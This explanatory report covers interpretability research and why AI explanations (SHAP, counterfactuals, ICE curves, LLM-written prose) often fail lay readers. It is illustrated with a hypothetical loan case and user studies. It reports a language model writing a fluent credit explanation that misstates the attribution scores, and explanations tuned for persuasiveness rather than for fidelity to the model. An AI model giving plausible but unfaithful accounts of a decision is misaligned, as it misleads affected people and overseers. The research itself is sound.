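# Why AI explanations often fail the people who need them: unsolved problems in interpretability research

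## Explanation methods, their outputs and their readers

Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI model behaves as it does. In this report, the term includes "explainable AI" (XAI), which some researchers treat as a separate field. Most of the models studied are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers called weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that developers specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. No engineer writes the rules that the finished network follows, so nobody can look up the reason for one of its outputs. Researchers have built many methods for recovering such reasons, and these methods produce very different kinds of explanation.

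### One refusal and what each method returns

In a hypothetical case, Ruth applies for a loan. A neural network scores her application 42 out of 100. The lender requires at least 60, so it refuses her. The network uses four facts about her: her income, the length of her credit history, how often she pays on time, and the share of her card limit she is using, which is 80%.

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For Ruth it might return −14 for card use, −6 for her short credit history, +3 for punctual payment and +1 for income. These add up to −16, the difference between her 42 points and the average of 58 in a reference group of applicants. LIME, an older alternative, makes many slightly altered copies of her application, records how the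 network scores them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are the feature scores.

A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the input that would have produced a different output. Ruth's might be that the application would have reached 60 points with 35% of the card limit in use instead of 80%. The algorithms that generate these explanations usually look for the smallest change that would produce the different output.

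An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how Ruth's score changes as one feature varies and her other features stay fixed. For example, her score might stay at 42 points as her card use falls from 100% to 70%, then rise to 60 points at 35%. Paying off a little of her debt would therefore not raise her score, a fact that neither the SHAP scores nor the counterfactual shows.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings. While a network processes an input, each layer holds a list of numbers, called its activation. Researchers search these lists for internal features, which are patterns that go with a concept and change the model's behaviour when someone strengthens or suppresses them. (The word "feature" also refers to the facts on Ruth's form, which are a different thing.) A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together produce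 a behaviour. Ruth might receive a diagram in which one pattern responds to heavy borrowing on a short record and lowers the score. In practice, researchers do most of this work on transformers, the networks behind chatbots, so such a diagram for a small credit model is largely hypothetical.

A language model can also write Ruth an explanation in ordinary prose, and it matters whether that model also made the decision. The lender may have used a different model for the decision and given its SHAP scores to the language model to turn into a readable paragraph. Or the language model may have assessed the application itself, and either explains its answer afterwards or writes out steps before giving it. For the first arrangement, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) reports that language models reproduce a ranking of features well when they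 are given it, but match it poorly when they must work it out themselves.

For images, the usual output is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the network's result. One common method estimates this influence by calculating how much the result would change if the pixel changed slightly. If the lender's network read a photograph of Ruth's payslip, the heatmap might highlight the figure for net pay.

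These outputs suit different questions, and which one is useful depends on who is asking. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, match feature attribution to "why this outcome?", counterfactuals to "how could it come out differently?" and ICE curves to "what if this one thing changed?"

### Who reads the explanation, and for what

Liao and Varshney sort the people who want explanations into five groups. One is business owners deciding whether to adopt a system. The other four have some part in Ruth's case.

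The developer who built the network wants to find faults in it, and will go through thousands of SHAP scores to learn whether it leans too heavily on card use. The loan officer is a domain expert who knows lending but not machine learning, and has to decide whether to follow the score or override it. Ruth, the person affected, wants to know what she could change, or whether she has grounds to contest the refusal. A regulator checks whether the lender's practice complies with the law. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026), in most jurisdictions a credit applicant gains a right to be told the reason for the decision, and the regulator gains an interest in whether that reason is the one that produced it.

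Pratama and Tseng also point out that attribution produces a row of signed numbers, in units of probability or log-odds, which neither a loan officer nor an applicant reads. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) argues more generally that the standard methods help experts debug and improve models but often fail everyday users, who need something they can understand and act on. Research on the internals of language models is even further from what these users need. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) describe a schoolboy, Nadeem, who asks whether ChatGPT can help with his homework. OpenAI researchers had published work on what activates individual neurons in a language model, and Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing what activates neuron #2142 would help Nadeem use the chatbot better.

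The four groups are still a rough guide. Liao and Varshney observe that a doctor getting to know a risk-scoring tool wants an overview of how it works, but when seeing a patient, the same doctor wants the reasons for that patient's score.

### Four links from computation to action

Four steps connect the network to what Ruth does next: the model computes, a method produces an output about that computation, a reader forms a belief from the output, and the reader acts. An explanation can fail at any of these steps, and getting one right does not fix a failure at another. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) reports that the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted a similar three-stage framing in 2018, which separated the explainable model from the interface that presents its explanation to a user.

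At the first link, the computation may not contain what the reader wants to know. Pratama and Tseng trained a credit model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. An earlier default on the applicant's record ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs by SHAP score. But the second-highest input was the lender's own grade for the loan, which already reflects past defaults. A refusal letter based on these scores would describe the model accurately but mislead the applicant about the decision, because it would leave out the default.

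The second link fails when the output misdescribes the computation. Barez and colleagues mention attribution methods whose results turned out to be insensitive to the model's weights. A heatmap that stays the same when someone scrambles those weights can provide little information about the network.

Evidence on the third link comes from *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), which reports interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. The participants studied explanations of a small neural network's score for one credit applicant. All nine correctly identified which features had counted against the applicant. Four of them then treated a negative SHAP score as showing which way to move the feature; one reasoned that the negative features must be too low and needed raising. The same reasoning would lead Ruth to borrow more on her card. Which way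 to move a feature is outside the explanatory scope of SHAP scores, where explanatory scope means the set of conclusions that an explanation can support. Nine interviews are too few to show how common the mistake is, but they do show that people can make it even when the output is correct.

An explanation can also get through the first three links and change nothing. Upol Ehsan describes such a case in The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*. A technology company had built an AI system to help security analysts tidy up firewall settings. It was accurate and explained its recommendations, but almost nobody used it. The company assumed that the system needed better explanations. When Ehsan interviewed the analysts, they said that they, not the system, would be blamed for its mistakes, so ignoring it was safer. They wanted to see which colleagues had accepted or rejected similar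 recommendations, and why. Use rose sharply once the system showed this. This is a consultant's account of his own project and gives no figures, but the analysts' reason for ignoring the system is plausible.

An explanation can help people make better decisions even when it doesn't reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a program that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. When the model is right, the program highlights random meaningful words; when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any of its answers, but people trust the sensible-looking explanations more, so they make better decisions with the program than without it.

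### Faithfulness and intelligibility

Faithfulness is the standard for the second link, and it measures how closely an explanation matches what the model did. The standard for the third link is intelligibility, or how well the intended reader can follow the explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

Pratama and Tseng give an example of an explanation that is intelligible but not faithful. They gave a language model the main SHAP and LIME scores for one applicant, a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. Their credit model put the chance of default at 94%. In a fluent paragraph, the language model attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income, rented home and venture plans. According to the scores, however, age, income and venture plans had all lowered the estimated risk. The paragraph also omitted the size of the loan,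 which had raised the risk most, with a score nearly three times that of the next factor.

This is one audited case from a model of 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Pratama and Tseng say it does not establish a failure rate. They checked the paragraph against the attribution scores, not the credit model itself, so any error in the scores would be additional. The case does show that careful prompting is not enough. The prompt asked for two or three sentences based on named factors, but nothing in the system checked the output.

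It is easier to produce an explanation that is faithful but unintelligible. A printout of every weight in Ruth's network and every multiplication it performed on her application would match the computation exactly, but she could do nothing with it. Verbal explanations can also be faithful but unintelligible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one language model puts another model's activations into words and a second component rebuilds the activations from those words. Nothing in this setup forces the words to keep their ordinary meanings, so they could become a private code that the second component decodes perfectly but no human can read.

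Many papers contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Plausibility is related to understandability but distinct from it, since a reader can understand an explanation without believing it. Jacovi and Goldberg think the combination of high plausibility and low faithfulness may be the worst. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. Reading the explanation more carefully would not reveal the error. Jacovi and Goldberg also remark that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation.

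They also doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful. An explanation approximates a computation and so loses information, which means it must differ from the computation for some inputs. They therefore propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose. More recent evidence is consistent with treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict the explaining models' behaviour, though some explanations were badly misleading. Faithfulness remains hard to measure, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open validation problem.

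How much an explanation needs to reveal about a model's internals depends largely on what the reader will do with it. Ehsan and Riedl argue that an explanation can be useful without describing those internals, just as people give workable accounts of their thinking while knowing nothing about their neurons. For chatbots, they suggest asking easier, related questions whose answers the user can check, to see whether the model is competent on the subject. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, also want explanations that people can act on, but they require faithfulness first, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer needs to know how reliable the model is on that topic, and testing it from outside may be enough to find out. Ruth is about to spend money changing something about her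 finances, and that money will be wasted if the explanation names the wrong thing.

### "Inmates running the asylum"

The charge that explanations serve the wrong people goes back to a workshop paper, *Explainable AI*, in which Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves and not for the intended users. They borrowed the comparison from *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, in which Alan Cooper blames awkward software on programmers who design for people like themselves. As an illustration, they quickly scanned the workshop's short reading list and found that few of the papers cited research on how people explain things and only one had based its method on such research. They proposed starting from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, which had studied explanation for decades and had found, among other things, that people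 who ask "why this?" usually mean "why this and not that?"

Miller made the same case in an invited talk recorded in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), and it caught on. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) credits the complaint with a "substantial paradigm shift" towards the people who receive explanations. A year later Liao and Varshney described a research community on human-centred explanation, which is designed for and judged by what a particular person needs to understand or do. They argue that explainability depends on what the recipient already knows and wants, so it is not a property of a model. The community has its own workshop at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Beretta and Rinzivillo wrote *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) for that workshop.

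Practice has moved more slowly. In 2024, Ehsan and Riedl repeated the asylum charge and added that most deployed explanation systems still served AI engineers and neglected end users. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) argues that even the human-centred camp still treats an explanation as something to show a user, when it could be something the two sides work out in conversation. Developers are readers too, and a tool that helps them find a fault in a credit model does Ruth some good even if she never sees it. Problems arise when the lender sends her the developer's output unchanged.

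## What people want to know when they ask why

Tim Miller had urged AI researchers to learn from philosophy and psychology. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017, published in a journal in 2019) surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. It deals with everyday explanations, which answer why a particular thing happened, and draws out four findings that Miller believed most AI researchers did not know. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes, not the full set. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. And they explain things in conversation, adjusting to what the listener already knows.

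### Why this rather than that

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?" P, the fact, is what happened. Q, the foil, is what the person asking expected or had in mind instead, often without saying so. Miller gives the example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat was a reason to do either. The philosopher Peter Lipton made this into a rule, the Difference Condition, which says that an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening.

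Under this rule, "Why was I refused?" has several right answers. Suppose the same lender approved Ruth a year ago, when she was using 30% of her card limit. Suppose it has also just approved her colleague Daniel, who matches her on income, punctuality and card use but has a twenty-year credit history. Miller, following Van Bouwel and Weber, divides contrasts into three types, and Ruth could ask about any of them.

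| What Ruth compares | Her full question | A right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes for herself | Why did the lender refuse me rather than approve me? | At 80% card use she scores 42; at 35% she would have scored 60 |
| Herself and another person | Why did it refuse me when it approved Daniel? | Her credit history is much shorter |
| Herself now and earlier | Why did it refuse me this year when it approved me last year? | Her card use has risen from 30% to 80% |

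Card use has the largest SHAP score in Ruth's case, but it cannot explain why her result differs from Daniel's, since he uses his card just as heavily. Her short credit history also cannot explain why her result changed since last year, because it was even shorter then. She might also wonder why the lender refused her outright instead of offering a smaller loan. That depends on the lender's rules rather than the network, because loan size is not one of the network's four inputs.

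SHAP scores explain a contrast, though probably not the one Ruth would ask about. They explain why her total differs from the reference group's average of 58 points, but the lender would refuse someone with 58 points too. The lender could get closer to Ruth's question by calculating the scores against a group of approved applicants, which only requires changing a setting.

Counterfactual explanations fit Miller's account better, and *Semantics and explanation* (2020) singles out contrast as the most striking match. They work less well for images. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps* (2021) gives the example of a user who asks why a system found a tumour in a mammogram rather than no tumour. The counterfactual answer is that it would not have found one if certain pixels had not been white. This answer is contrastive, but doctors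 do not think about breast tissue in pixels. *Semantics and explanation* adds that in deep neural networks these explanations can be adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that flip the network's output although a person would see no relevant difference. The method itself has to search for changes that mean something to the reader, because better wording cannot fix these problems.

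Contrastive explanation is also difficult because people seldom state the foil, and no algorithm solves this by itself. Lipton considered reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?" and showed that this amounts to asking for every cause of P. Miller suggests asking the person which foil they mean, or assuming they are comparing the result with the normal case. For example, a system that has diagnosed glaucoma could compare the patient with typical people who do not have it.

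Van Bouwel and Weber don't accept that every why-question has a foil. In their view, people who are simply curious may want a full causal explanation, and people ask for contrasts when something unexpected happens. That seems right. It makes little difference to Ruth, who presumably didn't expect to be refused, but it matters more for an auditor who wants to see how the network produces its scores in general.

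### A few causes out of many

A selected explanation gives only some of an event's causes, chosen for their relevance to the question. People have to select in this way. Miller describes a psychology experiment that used a story of a few paragraphs about a man who dies in a car crash. A diagram of the story's causal chain contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people explaining the crash mention only a few.

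People tend to choose causes that are abnormal or that differ between the fact and the foil. Faulty seals explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, because oxygen is present at every launch. People also prefer deliberate acts to accidents as explanations, and when they imagine a different outcome, they tend to change something that somebody could have controlled. By these standards, the best short answer for Ruth is probably her high card use, which she can reduce. Her short credit history also counted against her, but only time will lengthen it.

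Attribution methods return a score for every input. Showing only the top one or two saves space and could also keep the rest from obscuring the important one. Irrelevant information had a similar effect in an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger that Miller recounts. They asked people to predict a student's grades from his weekly hours of study, which were either 3 or 31. People who also received irrelevant details about the student made less extreme predictions, apparently because they assumed that everything they were told mattered. The effect disappeared in a later experiment in which the researchers said they had picked the details at random.

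Choosing causes by the size of their scores only roughly matches how people choose them. A loan officer would surely mention the earlier default first, but it ranked near the bottom in Pratama and Tseng's credit model. To select causes by abnormality or control, a system needs information that the scores do not contain, such as what is usual among applicants and what this applicant can change. In 2017 Miller knew of no study that had used the way people select causes to decide which of a model's causes to report.

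Short explanations have drawbacks, though. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct and how complete they were. People understood the recommender most accurately when the explanations were both correct and complete, although these took more mental effort. They liked correct but incomplete explanations least, and asked for more clarification when they got them. "Your card use is too high" is that kind of explanation, so it works best as a first answer, with more available if Ruth wants it.

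### Causes and probabilities

Under the heading "Probabilities probably don't matter", Miller reports that people find a probability or a statistical pattern less satisfying than a cause, though an explanation still has to be true or likely. He imagines a student asking a teacher why she got only 50% in an exam. Hearing that most students scored around 50% will not satisfy her. A reason why most students did so would be better, and a reason for her own mark would be better still.

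For Ruth, the equivalent is "Applicants like you often default." "You are using 80% of your card limit" is better, but she may ask why that should matter. The network learned from past loans that heavy card users default more often, but not why. Heavy card use may lead people to default, or both may follow from something else, such as losing a job. SHAP scores and counterfactuals only concern which inputs moved the score, so they don't help answer her question. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note that the field generally uses "explanation" to mean "how a model works, not how the world works".

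Better presentation can fix part of this mismatch. A lender can turn a score in log-odds into a sentence about card use without new research. But rewording the score cannot reveal a cause of default. Somebody would have to establish that cause from evidence about borrowers and then check that the network's use of card data reflects it. Until then, the lender can honestly answer "why does card use matter?" only by describing the statistical pattern, which Miller's evidence suggests Ruth will find unsatisfying.

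### Explanation as conversation

Miller calls explanation social because one person passes knowledge to another, based on what they think the other already knows. Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. Participants explained the assault to someone who already knew about George's character, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They tended to pick a cause that the listener had not heard. Miller connects this with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation, which are to say only what you have grounds to believe, say as much as the listener needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear. Miller thinks the rules apply to charts as well as speech.

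A clearer format alone can make people feel that they understand an explanation better. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested explanations of QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk, on members of the public and medical students. It compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that measures the effect of removing one feature at a time. People said that they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more, but the SHAP scores appeared only as charts, while some people saw Occlusion-1 as text. Occlusion-1 had no advantage over the SHAP charts when it was also shown as a chart, so the preference for it was at least partly a preference for text. However, the participants rated their own comprehension, and people can feel that they understand something when they don't.

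Follow-up questions are harder to provide for. Ruth might ask why her card balance counts against her at all when she pays it off every month. Most explanation methods produce one output and stop. A chat interface could answer some follow-ups by rerunning existing methods, such as by calculating a new counterfactual or comparing her with Daniel. It would also have to keep track of what Ruth knows and what she has misunderstood. In the early 1990s, Alison Cawsey built a system called EDGE that modelled its user's knowledge and allowed interruptions, though she evaluated it only informally on a few people. Most later systems did not follow its example. Afroogh and colleagues cite an analysis by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, which found that explanations that adapted through interaction contributed most to users' understanding but were used least. Language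 models have since made conversation much easier to build, but a fluent reply about card balances is only useful if it draws on the network that scored Ruth.

### Different readers, different foils

Ruth's foil is approval. The loan officer would have approved her and wants to know why the network disagrees, so his foil is his own judgement. A developer may ask why this version of the network scores her lower than the last one did. A regulator may ask why applicants from one district fail more often than similar applicants from another. Any of them could receive a true explanation that answers one of the other questions instead of their own.

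Medicine has the most direct evidence on how needs differ. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an AI system's output and act on it within their existing work, while the experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians' needs also varied with their role and the clinical situation. But some doctors do want to know about the system as a whole, beyond its accuracy, as pathologists did in a study of AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis by Cai and colleagues, cited in *Clinicians' Voice* (2024).

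Afroogh and colleagues define a black box relative to its audience. A model can be opaque to developers because they cannot follow the computation, to domain experts because they cannot see scientific reasoning behind the output, and to lay users because they cannot make everyday sense of it. Removing one kind of opacity leaves the others in place. By Afroogh and colleagues' definition, a scientific explanation must connect the prediction with causes, domain knowledge or experimental evidence in a way that makes sense to experts in the field. For a pathologist, that would presumably mean referring to cell nuclei and gland structure, which a heatmap of influential pixels does not do. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the field should stop trying to explain black boxes after the fact, and should instead use systems tailored to particular communities and have experts verify outputs. The differences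 between readers do not require such a drastic step, since they are an equally good reason to write several explanations.

Patients and doctors differ too. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) describes a clinical-scenario study in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations. Patients reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual reasoning. In such reports, "significantly" usually means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, which may still be small. The result would make sense if patients, like Ruth, tend to wonder what would have led to a different outcome.

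*Assessing Doctor and Patient explanation and information needs of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kazokas, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, used a scenario about a low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. Patients preferred long mechanistic explanations, while doctors preferred brief causal ones and were less satisfied overall. The answers to open questions may be more useful than these preferences. Patients wanted to understand their illness and the treatment options, while doctors asked about differential diagnosis, deciding between diseases that could produce the same symptoms. That is a contrastive question whose foil is another disease, so an explanation of why the scan shows a tumour rather than healthy tissue would not answer it.

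A single patient's needs also change during treatment. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI diagnostic systems* (2021) describes interviews with physicians about how they explain diagnoses. The physicians used logical arguments, test results, images, analogies and even emotional appeals, depending on the patient and the stage of diagnosis. Few AI systems took this into account. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026) still describes a gap in knowledge about which types of explanation clinicians themselves value most.

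### Starting from the reader's mental model

If readers differ this much, designers could find out how they think about a task before designing the explanation. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, published in October 2026, describes a procedure for this called MIND-X. A mental model is a person's own picture of how something works. Designers start with a trained classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, then study how its users think about the same task. They instruct a language model to put the classifier's results into terms users recognise. Next they decide what the explanation should achieve, have a language model adapt it to that goal and audience, and test it on people.

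The researchers tried this on a classifier that detects fake online reviews. They interviewed ten people, who judged reviews by whether the writer described real experience, whether the story was coherent, whether the emotion seemed plausible, and what the reviewer's motive might be. The researchers added these cues to the language model's prompts. Then 166 people recruited online rated the resulting explanations and a standard alternative, which highlights the words that most influenced the classifier. They rated the written explanations higher on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

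The study does not claim that its explanations are better in general, and it treats the highlighted words as a typical example of existing methods, not as a directly comparable alternative. The QCancer results also call for caution because the written explanations differed from the highlights in both content and format, so some of their advantage may have come from being in sentences. Comparing them with prose written without the interview findings would have shown how much the mental models added.

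### When the explanation suits the reader but not the model

A more serious worry about MIND-X is that its prompts tell the language model to refer to cues that users find meaningful, but the classifier may not use those cues. The study criticizes highlighting because the highlighted words reflect statistical correlations the classifier has learned, not what people look for in a review. If that is how the classifier works, then "this review is fake because its story doesn't hang together" describes how the reader would have decided, not how the classifier did. Persuasiveness even counts as an advantage in the study, although the participants' ratings measure only how people respond to an explanation and cannot show whether it matches the classifier.

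Miller writes that when an explanation is meant to generate trust, persuading people that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than giving its true cause. He acknowledges that the explainer and the person asking then have different goals. In Ruth's case, the lender wants her to accept the refusal, while she wants to understand it.

The preferences that Miller lists make drift more likely. In experiments by Tania Lombrozo, people read about a patient's symptoms and chose between one disease that explained them all and a combination of several diseases. Many chose the single disease even when given figures showing that the combination was more probable, and they switched only when it was much more probable. A system that learned to give people the explanations they rate highly could therefore learn to oversimplify.

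Professional training makes people harder to mislead, but their approval is still not a safe test of an explanation. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians to rate several ways of explaining a diagnosis. The physicians preferred a box drawn around the relevant part of the image, together with a written report. Across all the methods tested, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people using a dermatology tool that gave polished, plain-language explanations. These explanations could convince people of wrong diagnoses. The effect was much weaker among those with clinical training, but it was still present.

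An explanation can suit its reader without drifting in this way. The lender can mention only Ruth's card use, in plain words, and the statement will still be about the network. Anyone with access to the network can check it by lowering the card-use figure and scoring the application again. Designers using MIND-X could add a similar check before an explanation reaches the reader, by changing the cue it mentions and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes. Changing a number on a form is easy, but to test the claim that a review's "story doesn't hang together", somebody would have to make the story coherent without changing anything else about the review, which may not be possible.

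## What readers wrongly infer from a correct explanation

Ruth's SHAP score of −14 for card use is correct, and it supports the conclusion that her card use counted against her. She might also conclude that using less of her limit would raise her score. That happens to be true, but it is an unsupported inference, because the −14 only compares her as she is now with a reference group of applicants. It doesn't show what would happen if she changed her card use. Unsupported inferences are harder to notice when they turn out to be true.

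### One score, two opposite remedies

It takes only one feature to show how the luck can run out. Let x be the number of loans an applicant currently has, and suppose a lender's model computes the score as

f(x) = −(x − 3)²

An applicant with three loans gets the highest possible score, 0. Applicants with fewer or more loans score lower, perhaps because those with fewer have little track record and those with more look overstretched. Half of the reference group have two loans and half have four, so they all score −1 and the average is −1. Because the number of loans, x, is the only feature, SHAP attributes to it the whole difference between an applicant's score and the average.

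Anna has one loan and Boris has five.

- Anna scores −(1 − 3)² = −4, so her attribution is −4 − (−1) = −3.
- Boris scores −(5 − 3)² = −4, so his attribution is also −4 − (−1) = −3.

Anna and Boris have identical explanations, so a reader can't tell from the −3 that Anna should raise x and Boris should lower it. If each took out one more loan, Anna's score would rise from −4 to −1, while Boris's would fall from −4 to −9.

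An ICE curve plots the score for every value of x, but it can't replace the SHAP score because it contains no information about the reference group. If everyone in that group had three loans, the average would be 0 and both attributions would become −4, but the curve would stay the same. This example is artificially simple, but researchers have proved more general limits for attribution methods.

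### Leaky explanations

Xuan and colleagues call explanations like these leaky, meaning that they are simplifications people can interpret correctly only if they know the hidden details. The term comes from software, where the programmer Joel Spolsky described "leaky abstractions" in 2002. These hide complicated machinery from users who still need to understand it when something goes wrong.

SHAP's chart doesn't show that the scores come from a comparison with other applicants, not from changing the feature. Anna can find out whether her number of loans counted against her without knowing this, but she needs to know it to work out what to do next. A chart that answers the first question well can therefore still mislead her about the second.

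This makes leakiness different from limited scope. Every explanation has limits, and they do no harm until a reader goes beyond them without noticing. It also means the reader isn't entirely at fault. Readers' biases may affect what they assume about a chart, but they have to assume something because the chart leaves out the detail.

### What nine people inferred

Xuan and colleagues held nine interviews to find the point at which people infer more than an explanation supports. Their network used six facts about each applicant to score applications for a higher credit-card limit. An applicant called Alex scored 31 and needed 50. Participants saw his SHAP scores, a counterfactual and his ICE curves, one at a time, and answered the same four questions about each. No single explanation contained enough information to answer all four.

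| Question about Alex | SHAP scores | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact on his score? | Can answer | Cannot; 7 of 9 inferred an answer | Cannot; 9 of 9 did |
| Did this feature count for or against him? | Can answer | Cannot; 4 of 9 did | Cannot; 6 of 9 did |
| Would raising this feature raise or lower his score? | Cannot; 4 of 9 did | Cannot; 1 of 9 did | Can answer |
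| What could he change to reach 50? | Cannot; 3 of 9 did | Can answer | Can answer |

Participants generally read an explanation correctly when it contained the answer. When it didn't, they assumed something about how the explanation worked and reasoned from that assumption, often sensibly. They rarely concluded that the answer was missing.

For example, one participant decided that Alex's rate of on-time payment had affected his score most because it had the steepest ICE curve. But a steep curve only shows that the score would change a lot if the rate changed. If Alex pays on time as often as the average applicant, his payment record may explain none of the difference between his score and theirs. Another participant reasoned that if the counterfactual involved increasing a value, the current value must have lowered Alex's score. But someone who pays on time more often than most people may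 already have a higher score because of it, and could raise it further by never missing a payment.

All nine also assumed that the trends in Alex's curves would hold for other applicants. Those trends may not hold, because the same feature can affect a network's output differently depending on the rest of the application.

Participants assumed that they could add up the gains from several ICE curves to reach 50. The study counts this inference as sound, but it is a little doubtful. Each curve changes one feature and holds the others fixed, so the sum is exact only if each feature's effect doesn't depend on the others, and in a neural network it often does.

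*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan et al., 2023) found that people were good at interpreting what an explanation stated but poor at recognising what it left unspecified. They were most likely to read too much into the explanations they understood best. Counterfactuals were harder to understand but misled people less, though the seven people who misread Alex's counterfactual suggest that counterfactuals can still mislead quite often.

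### Why more explanations didn't help

The interviewers next showed participants a dashboard with all three explanations, which together answered all four questions. Participants still tended to choose the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One could not make sense of the SHAP scores and ignored them. The extra charts sometimes strengthened the original mistake. Another participant, who had ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP scores seemed to agree and took this as proof that ICE curves can rank features.

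Finally, each participant picked one explanation and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot used a language model to identify what the person wanted to know, then ran the appropriate method and showed the result. This made the right information easier to find, but participants often kept their misunderstandings. One person read about SHAP scores and still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another asked why ICE curves couldn't rank features, and insisted on using them anyway because they showed both the current position and the effect of changes.

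The chatbot had given them a suitable chart without saying why the first chart couldn't answer the question. Research on learning has similarly found that correct information often fails to dislodge misconceptions. "Refutation texts" work better. They state the mistaken belief, explain why it is wrong and supply a correct alternative.

### How the Explanation Navigator works

Xuan and colleagues built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, on this principle. Suppose someone is looking at an ICE curve and asks which feature matters most. The system takes four steps:

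1. It identifies what the person wants to know, in this case a ranking of features.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide that. For each method, the researchers wrote an entry describing its purpose, how it works and what people cannot conclude from it, including mistakes from the interviews.
3. If the explanation cannot answer the question, the system says so and gives the reason. An ICE curve changes one feature and holds the others fixed, so it doesn't measure how much each feature contributed to the current score.
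4. It presents an explanation that can answer the question, here the SHAP scores, and says why this one is suitable. The ICE curve stays on the screen for comparison.

If the current explanation already contains the answer, the system skips the last two steps and answers. It mentions only the limit that bears on the question, because a full list of the method's assumptions would leave the reader to work out which ones mattered. A language model, GPT-5.1, interprets the questions and writes the replies. Ordinary programs calculate the scores and draw the charts, so the language model can't invent the chart values, although it can still choose the wrong chart. The researchers checked 100 of the 1,251 questions that people asked the Navigator and found that it had picked the right tool for 83.

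### Testing the Navigator on 316 people

In the experiment, each participant saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves. A third received only the explanation and a brief note on what it showed. Another third could question a version of the Navigator that stopped after step 3, so it explained the limit but offered no alternative. The rest used the full Navigator. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

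The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot that explains limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
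| SHAP scores, out-of-scope questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, out-of-scope questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

On the out-of-scope questions, people who saw only ICE curves picked "cannot tell" less often than they would have by choosing at random, which would be roughly a quarter of the time. This suggests that the curves led them to particular wrong answers.

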